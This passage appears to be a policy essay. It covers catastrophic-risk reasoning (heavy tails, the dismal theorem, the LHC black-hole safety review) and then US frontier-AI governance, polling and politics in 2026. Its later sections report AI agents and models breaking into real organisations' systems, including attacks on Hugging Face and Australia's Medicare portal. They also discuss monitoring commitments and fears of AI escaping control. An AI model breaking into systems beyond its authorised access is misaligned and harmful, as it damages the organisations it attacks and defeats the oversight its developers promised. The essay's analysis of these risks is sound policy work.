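The possibility of a catastrophe doesn't cause this problem by itself. If the chance of exceeding *x* were *x*^(−2), the average loss would be just under £2 million with either cap. The average grows without limit only when losses above ten times a given size are at least a tenth as likely as losses above that size. In the earlier example, they are about a third as likely.

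Nobody knows whether losses from frontier AI follow a curve like this. There is also no obvious upper limit to those losses. The death of everyone alive seems like a natural maximum, but some people would also count all the later generations who would never be born.

### The dismal theorem

In a 2009 article, the economist Martin Weitzman described a more extreme version of the problem in climate economics. He argued that scientists have too little data to know how widely the climate's response to greenhouse gases could vary. Once they account for this uncertainty, the probability of very bad outcomes falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse.

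He combined this with a standard assumption that an extra pound is worth more to the poor. If *C* is what people have left to consume, economists often take the value of an extra pound to be *C*^(−η), where η is a positive number. Setting *C* = e^(−*z*) makes *z* a measure of how bad the disaster is. An extra pound is then worth e^(η*z*), which grows exponentially with *z*, while the probability of such a disaster falls only as a power of *z*. This growth outweighs the falling probability, so the average value of an extra pound in the future is infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to leave slightly more for that future.

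He didn't recommend doing so. He thought the true answer was finite, because people don't put an infinite value on the survival of civilisation, but that it would depend heavily on the value economists chose, which has the same role as *M*. He concluded that officials shouldn't present precise cost-benefit figures for such risks as if they were reliable. He listed other threats that might raise the same problem, including runaway computer systems.

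William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only if the probabilities of worse outcomes fall slowly enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as people approach destitution. A society that valued money this way would pay almost any price to remove a minuscule chance of an asteroid impact, and no society does. In his own climate model, a catastrophe also required several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to react as the warming became obvious.

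Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't require unlimited spending. His point about reacting in time is less reassuring for AI, since thieves could copy a dangerous model before officials knew there was a problem. Weitzman's more modest warning still holds. An official can repeat her calculation with several values of *M* and publish the results. If the decision is the same each time, people don't need to agree on the worst case. If it changes, she should defend her choice of *M* publicly.

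### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Governments have already had to reassure people about an experiment whose worst outcome was the end of the world. In 1999 the press asked whether a new particle collider on Long Island, New York, might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) describes how the official answer changed over the next nine years.

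Physicists first said no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001 two groups of theorists showed that, on certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, was already building it. A CERN group concluded in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once by emitting Hawking radiation, which no experiment had detected. A year later a leading expert on Hawking radiation questioned the theory behind it. CERN then commissioned work that would hold even if black holes didn't evaporate.

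The safety review that followed, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Its main evidence was cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider would produce. More than 3 × 10²² of them have done so since the planet formed. Each of the collider's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime, so the equivalent of the whole experiment had already happened about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

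The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates is moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas something made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that a charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth anyway. A neutral one would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser, and astronomers can see that such stars survive. If theory allowed a black hole to grow too slowly to have a visible effect on those stars, it would also take billions of years to harm the Earth.

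Critics also objected to who made the argument. Johnson says that all five reviewers were theorists at CERN, though the review lists one of them at an institute in Moscow. In 2010 John Ellis, the review's first author, told a magazine that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", but that CERN owed people a demonstration that its arguments were valid. A physicist would probably read this as confidence in the cosmic-ray evidence, but calling a safety review a foregone conclusion makes it look less credible.

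Opponents also had little success in court. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit to stop CERN's collider for lack of jurisdiction (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). CERN has legal immunity in its host countries, Switzerland and France. By 2009, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in 2010. It held that a complainant must give a coherent account of how a feared disaster could happen, however large the disaster. Otherwise people could force the state to act by making their warnings ever more extreme.

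### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made an objection that doesn't depend on knowing any physics. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance if its argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster, *A* a sound argument and ¬*A* a flawed one. The chance people care about is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) × P(¬*A*)

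Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. The second half of the formula is then 1 in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Mistakes of this kind are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. The physicists who designed an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

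One influential paper on the Long Island collider put the risk from strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched, at less than 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, but nobody knew that when the collider started running.

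The weak part of this objection is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A mistake in a safety report isn't evidence that the machine is dangerous, and most physicists who found an error in the cosmic-ray calculation would still have expected the Earth to survive. If that chance is one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the possibility of error adds almost nothing to the risk. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the figure should be, but reply that CERN hadn't justified a low one. If the public would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and only 1 in 10,000 such arguments were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%.

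Ord and colleagues argue convincingly that the published number is not the risk, but they can't say what the risk is. Officials can still reduce the chance of error by using several independent arguments. If two truly independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The 2008 review used several layers of physics arguments for this reason, though most of them relied on the same few people and theories. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a second team look for dangers.

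HSE had been applying a rough version of the same idea to nuclear reactors. In 1992 it wouldn't accept a claim that any computer-based safety system would fail less often than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed, because complex software may hide faults that no practical test would find. It insisted on a simpler, hard-wired backup. A company that claimed its AI safeguards would fail only once in a billion attempts ought to face similar disbelief.

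### Why most people let the collider run

There is little direct evidence about why the public went along with CERN. Some people surely weren't paying attention, and others were resigned to it because hardly anyone could stop the machine. But CERN's assurance also had strengths that a government defending an AI release would struggle to copy.

People with no training in physics could follow the main argument for the Large Hadron Collider's safety, which was that similar collisions had happened many times in nature without destroying the Earth. Frontier AI has no such natural precedent. Nearly all physicists also agreed that the collider was safe, with a few exceptions such as the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga, who argued that nobody could rule out a dangerous black hole. AI researchers are split, and many of them put the chance of catastrophe higher than any nuclear regulator would accept.

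AI companies profit from a release, whereas nobody stood to get rich from finding the Higgs boson, the particle CERN was looking for. The CERN scientists would also have died with everyone else if the collider had caused a catastrophe. AI developers share that kind of risk, but this is less reassuring when a developer believes a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, because holding back then seems pointless.

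The space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch, may be a closer comparison. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses it to argue that when the possible harm is enormous, even a modest chance of it should be enough for officials to take a warning seriously. One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by inventing a large enough disaster. The reply is that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

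That reply is partly fair. Many specialists fear AI and can describe how the harm would come about, unlike the complainant in Germany. But *Challenger*'s engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, and nobody has comparable data showing AI systems coming close to killing everyone. The high estimates are a clearer reason to investigate than to impose any particular restriction.

### Four official answers

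Governments that can't calculate a risk still have to act. They have mostly defended their decisions in one of four ways.

Precaution, the EU's principle of acting before the science is settled, also guides Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE becomes stricter as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible or fall on later generations. Where it can't calculate a risk, it imagines credible scenarios, up to the worst possible one, and regulates against those. Precaution sometimes leads to a ban, as in 1967, when Britain prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, because nobody was confident that any controls would work. The best argument for precaution is that extinction is permanent, while people can recover from an unnecessary delay.

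Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that precaution can forbid every option, because restrictions also harm people. People might have used a delayed model to find a drug or stop a pandemic. If officials imagine the worst result of releasing it, they should also imagine the worst result of not releasing it. This objection is a serious problem for a general rule of precaution, but less so for a short delay with a stated purpose.

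**Continuing until harm is shown** puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying things, having small accidents and learning from them. Banning a technology prevents that learning. People have also feared many technologies that turned out well, and it is easy to imagine a disaster. This policy works when the first accident is small, visible and survivable. It does not protect against a disaster that comes without warning, so a minister who relies on it should explain why she expects a warning.

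**A fixed threshold** lets people know the rule before they know which company it will hurt. They can hold the government to it, and a minister can't quietly relax it for a favoured firm. Even a good threshold needs careful definition. An inquiry into another nuclear station proposed that workers' average risk should stay below 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a regulatory limit because a plant could lower the average by counting workers who were hardly exposed. Defining a threshold is harder for frontier AI because nobody can measure whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is above or below 1 in 10,000. Officials have to use something they can measure, such as a test score, which may not reflect how dangerous the model is.

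**Staged permission** allows a little use at a time. A developer might first run a model on an isolated network, then give it to a few hospitals, then sell it to everyone, with an official decision at each stage. Officials can do this without knowing the total risk, as long as they know whether they could recover from the worst that could happen at the next stage. In the heavy-tailed example, the trial itself would determine *M*, which the official had only assumed.

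Staging looks like the most defensible of the four when nobody agrees on the worst harm, because people with very different fears can accept the same next step. It still depends on the barriers holding, since a thief can steal a model during the first stage, and the British institute has found models acting against real organisations during its tests. Some dangers may also appear only when millions of people use a system. Each small step makes the next one harder to refuse, because more customers will rely on the model. Permission should therefore lapse unless officials renew it.

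### What a safe record can show

A permissive government deserves little credit for a safe record when disasters are rare. If the chance of disaster is *p* each year, the chance of *n* safe years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A technology with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of disaster has about a 90% chance of causing none in ten years. One that is a hundred times safer has a 99.9% chance, so ten safe years are only weak evidence of which kind of technology the government has allowed.

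It would take about 30,000 years without a disaster to show from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000. Developers replace AI models long before any model could build up such a record.

The evidence is weaker still if the disaster would leave nobody to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that even if high-energy collisions often destroyed planets, every observer would be living on a planet that had survived. They addressed this problem by considering when planets formed. If such disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before anything had gone wrong, but the Earth formed fairly late. No similar method is available for AI, which has existed on one planet for a few decades.

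Smaller failures are more informative. Ord and colleagues suggest that a theory which predicts rare catastrophes should also predict how often minor accidents happen, which people can check. Suppose an AI office predicts that one break-in a year will get past its safeguards, and nine do. Citizens then have good reason to doubt its estimate for the catastrophe as well. If no break-ins are found, that supports the office's case only if someone was looking for them. HSE does not accept a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, but it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing.

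### Risks imposed across borders

HSE wrote in 1992 that the people who have to bear a risk are entitled to judge whether it is tolerable. It noted in the same document that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern England, but it left those reactors out of its calculations and described their risk as one that "exists and is accepted". British voters had no say in where France built them, so "accepted" can only have meant that Britain was putting up with the risk.

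In 2009, each of CERN's 20 member states had one vote on its council. Other countries had no vote, though a black hole created by CERN's collider would have swallowed them too.

A well-informed and honest public can still approve a release that is bad for the world. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year in the country that releases it, but its risks amount to an average of 50,000 deaths a year worldwide, 1% of them in that country. The country can then expect to save 1,000 of its own people a year and lose 500. Its citizens might accept their government's justification for excellent reasons without anyone having discussed the 49,500 expected deaths abroad.

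The 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal shows the harm that can result when a hazard crosses a border without adequate protection. Jasanoff points out that Union Carbide's process required storing large amounts of a very dangerous chemical on site. Americans had tolerated that in a thinly populated valley in West Virginia, but the Indian plant stood in a dense city with no experience of such a danger. When the victims sued in the United States, a judge sent the case back to India. Indian lawyers had developed new theories of a parent company's liability for such an accident, but these did not become part of American law.

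Austria has tried to refuse such risks outright by keeping nuclear power and genetically modified crops off its territory. This works well enough for crops, but in 2000 the Czech Republic opened a nuclear power station at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the border. Austrian protesters blocked border crossings, and that December the two governments agreed on safety measures and an exchange of information. Austria got no veto, and the reactors are still running.

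Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, a country that plans a power station or another listed project likely to cause serious environmental harm abroad must notify and consult the countries concerned. In 2016 the treaty's compliance committee found that Britain had broken it by failing to notify possibly affected countries about a new reactor at Hinkley Point. Those countries can comment on a project but can't forbid it, and the treaty's list of projects doesn't include the release of an AI model.

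## A justification most of the public rejected: the United States in 2026

Americans, unlike foreigners, have at least an indirect vote on whether an American company may release an AI model. Throughout 2026, their government gave them much the same justification, that the country must keep building frontier AI quickly and that the companies can police themselves. Most Americans told pollsters they wanted something else.

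### The administration's case

At the start of 2026, the administration was following the White House's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, in which Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

The slogan has a serious argument behind it. An American pause binds only Americans. If Chinese companies build equally dangerous models a few months later, the pause won't have removed the danger, and the United States will have less experience of testing such models and defending against them. The British institute's finding that Chinese open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking partly supports this argument. But it also weakens the case against a short delay, because a country with a lead of several months would still be ahead after losing a few weeks.

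Economic growth is the second reason. Trump says the technology will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. If he is even partly right, a delay deprives people of new medicines and higher incomes, and those losses are real even though nobody can name the people who suffer them.

The administration relies on voluntary commitments to address the remaining danger because developers know their models better than any official does and can change a safeguard within a day. A law written for this year's models may be out of date before a court has interpreted it. The first two reasons, competition with China and economic growth, depend heavily on these commitments, because they have to justify a much larger risk if the companies don't keep their promises.

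### What the accord requires

The companies made those promises at the White House on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken into other organisations' computers. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to

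1. monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and make sure they don't break into other systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
4. set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that somebody fixes the problems.

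The companies will also meet to agree on standards. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no government auditor and no common test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The auditor reports to the company's own board. None of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the results or sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

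The accord still gives employees and journalists a signed promise to point to when a company breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception, though "robust internal controls" may be too vague a promise to enforce this way. But a passed audit, like a testing office's approval, means little if no company ever fails one.

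The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

The official line soon changed. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. On 17 October Clayton said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His force was considering whether to make companies report incidents. Clayton presented this as building on the accord, but the accord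 let companies police themselves, and government policing implies a different view of who has the right to decide.

### The polls from January to October

Fox News polled 1,005 registered voters between 23 and 26 January. Six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace was right, and 6% thought it was too slow. Sixty-three percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, hardly changed from 2023.

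The Pew Research Center asked a similar question between 17 and 23 February. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 67% of adults had "not too much or no confidence" in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and that 59% had as little confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The sample was 5,119 people, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

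In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, two-thirds thought that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. Three weeks later Trump signed his June order on voluntary testing. PPC Land describes this as a return to an approach he had dropped 17 months earlier, when he revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety.

The autumn polls had more questions about danger and remedies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and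 another 47% wanted them to slow down.

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 31% approved of Trump's handling of it. Only 23% thought the Democrats would handle it better than the Republicans, 21% thought the reverse, and 39% trusted neither. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62% feared AI could escape human control.

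AP-NORC finished interviewing the day before the companies signed the accord, and Quinnipiac published the day after, so neither poll measured a considered reaction to it. The closest measure is Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October by a polling group that advises progressives. In that poll, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Even if the accord reassured people, most respondents still wanted more regulation.

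### Which part people rejected

No pollster seems to have read people the administration's reasons and asked whether they were good enough. But answers to other poll questions suggest which parts of the justification failed to persuade the public.

The public and the administration partly agree about the hazard. The accord deals mostly with hacking and weapons, and in the Quinnipiac poll 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. They disagree more about the worst case. Trump doesn't share the fear that AI could escape control and destroy humanity, according to iDNES.cz, while most Americans have at least some concern about it.

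Americans give competition with China a lower priority than keeping AI under human control or protecting workers. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who took part in the poll, couldn't see why another country's behaviour meant that Americans had to copy it.

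However, AP-NORC let respondents rate every item as important. Someone who rates staying ahead of China below human control of AI may still think that losing to China would be the quickest way to lose that control. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, but that sounds milder than a Chinese lead. Pollsters could learn more by asking half the sample whether they support safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and the other half whether they support them "even if China gets ahead".

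The government also undermined its argument that competition with China left no time for a few weeks of safety testing. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train AI, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Supporters say such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be true, but the sales make the argument against testing hard to defend to the public. The licensing records came out only on 19 November, so they can't have influenced the September polls.

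The rejection is clearest for the decider and the remedy. The accord relies on the leaders of AI companies, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in them. Since 86% of the same people wanted compulsory standards, the two groups must overlap by at least

74% + 86% − 100% = 60%

At least six in ten Americans therefore both distrusted the people the accord relies on and wanted a requirement instead of the promise it offers. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. The accord's use of independent evaluators is therefore popular, but people dislike that the company chooses the evaluator and faces no consequences for ignoring the findings.

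The 86% probably exaggerates how firmly people hold this view, because "independent safety standards" is hard to oppose. The majority for safety was much smaller when Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between safety and innovation, though the American public was among those that clearly preferred safety.

### Why fear of losing control barely rose

In October, 62% feared that AI could escape human control. That was about the same share as in August 2025, even though OpenAI's agents had since attacked the AI company Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, and Anthropic had admitted that its models had broken into real organisations.

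Some people were probably frightened already. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, talked to the Associated Press about the 1984 film *The Terminator*. An incident in which a machine gets out of hand teaches little to people who have long expected one. The incidents also harmed computers more visibly than they harmed people, and many Americans may not have heard of them or may have taken them for ordinary hacking.

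An average can also stay steady while groups move in opposite directions. In Pew's surveys, 59% of people lacked confidence in AI companies in both 2024 and 2026, but the share fell seven points among Republicans and rose six among Democrats. If fear of losing control shifted in the same way, the incidents may have worried Democrats while the president reassured Republicans. Comparing the two Reuters/Ipsos polls by party would show whether fear shifted this way. Sampling error could also mask a real rise of two or three points.

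The flat figure doesn't seem to be peculiar to one poll. Quinnipiac found that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (53%) had hardly changed since March. Yet Navigator Research found growing demand for regulation. People may have taken the summer's events as evidence about the companies, which had failed to control their own products, more than about AI. That would be sensible, because a break-in by an agent its maker was supposed to be watching is better evidence about the maker's precautions than about the chance of extinction. But Navigator measured the rise from a December 2025 survey, so something else in the first half of 2026 could also have caused it.

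### Judging the reasons or the president

American trust in the government on AI was already low by international standards, and the overall level changed little between 2024 and 2026. But the party whose supporters were more trusting in 2024 was the less trusting one by 2026. The table shows the share of each party's supporters, including people who lean towards it, with little or no confidence in the government on AI.

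| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The obvious explanation is that Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. Many people seem to have based their view of the regulator on their view of the president, as research on party cues would predict. In January, 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement told Fox News they had confidence in the government to regulate AI, compared with 36% of all voters.

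The government's policy also changed, so Democrats may have been judging the policy. Someone who wants strict rules has good reason to lose confidence in a government that revokes them. This explanation fits Republicans less well. In Navigator Research's poll, 61% of them wanted more regulation, but they had gained confidence in the regulator during a period when it mostly removed rules. Some may have thought Biden's rules were bad, which would make their change of mind reasonable, but probably few people had compared the two governments' rules.

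The question about companies offers a rough check on how much the party in power matters. In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more doubtful about the government than Democrats were, and in 2026 they were 13 points less doubtful, a swing of 29 points. For companies, the swing was 13 points. The election didn't change who ran the AI companies, so this smaller swing may reflect the industry's closeness to Trump or a growing disagreement about AI itself. The larger swing for government suggests that the party in power matters a good deal beyond these factors.

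Still, party loyalty can't explain most of the doubt, because more than half of each party lacked confidence in the government on AI even when their own party held the presidency. This was true of 54% of Democrats in 2024 and 61% of Republicans in 2026. Doubt was higher when the other party held the presidency, by 20 points among Democrats and 9 points among Republicans, so a different president would convince some people.

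Partisan disagreement has also spread from trust to the technology itself. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, liberals and conservatives were about equally willing to slow AI down. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. The questions differ, but people's views on AI now seem to depend more on their politics than they did in 2023. But a majority of Republicans disagreed with their own president about the pace, which suggests they were not simply following him.

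Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, before they have had time to pass a law on AI, so polling could help distinguish the effect of who governs from the effect of policy. If Pew repeats its question that month and Democratic respondents have become much more confident in the government, they will be responding to who governs. If their confidence rises only after Congress passes an AI law, and Republicans who want more regulation also become more confident, the policy will be the better explanation.

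### What the states offered instead

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on frontier AI on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House accord. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, which can seek fines if they don't. Newsom argued that California could protect the public and still let its AI industry grow. California and Illinois have also passed laws providing for audits of frontier developers.

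The same auditor might run the same tests under an audit law as under the accord. But under the accord a company has promised an audit and its board reads the results, whereas with an audit law a legislature requires the audit and the state can enforce that requirement. People can find the law convincing without trusting the company's leaders, which is an advantage when 74% of people don't trust them. An audit law also suits the American habit, described by Jasanoff, of taking such disputes to court.

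An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were with the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. Requiring audits by law doesn't make the tests any better. Most companies release the same model nationwide, so an audit in Illinois may also protect people in Texas, or endanger them if it is lax. Texans can't vote out Illinois legislators if that happens.

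The administration's main objection is that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Some members of Congress want a compromise. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override state laws weaker than its own rules but leave stricter ones in place.

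Nobody seems to have tested whether people in Illinois or California accept decisions about AI more readily than other Americans do, so it is only a reasonable guess that an enforceable audit would persuade people whom a voluntary one doesn't.

### Whether disapproval matters

Politicians can ignore an opinion that doesn't affect anyone's vote. Most Americans care more about prices than about AI, and Wisconsin voters polled before the November elections ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. About half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, so disapproval seems to drive away few of the companies' customers. Some people have given up. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," said Theusch, the truck driver.

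In an NBC exit poll for the 3 November elections, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, and the industry lost 40 of the 41 counted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups campaigning for faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

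This is weaker evidence about frontier AI than it looks. A data centre may raise the neighbours' electricity bills whether or not the model inside it is dangerous. News reports differ on whether the NBC question was about data centres or "AI and data centers", but a voter worried about her bills would answer both the same way. Exit polls also let people name several major factors, so 56% doesn't mean AI decided most votes. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

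Politicians responded to the anger anyway. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but before the election he announced a halt to new data centre permits. He lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium. Clayton spoke of a cop on the beat less than three weeks before the vote, though the summer's incidents could explain that regardless of the polls.

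Democrats won both houses of Congress, but they can't replace the administration's policy on their own. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill has to survive a presidential veto, which he thinks favours a light law over a strict one. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That isn't impossible, since most Republican voters want more regulation and a new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties. But by early December Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

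The new majorities can act sooner on public disclosure than on legislation, because committees can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask what model evaluations the Commerce Department's testing centre is now doing and whether leadership changes have affected its independence. From January, officials may have to explain under oath why the centre stopped publishing its reports on models.
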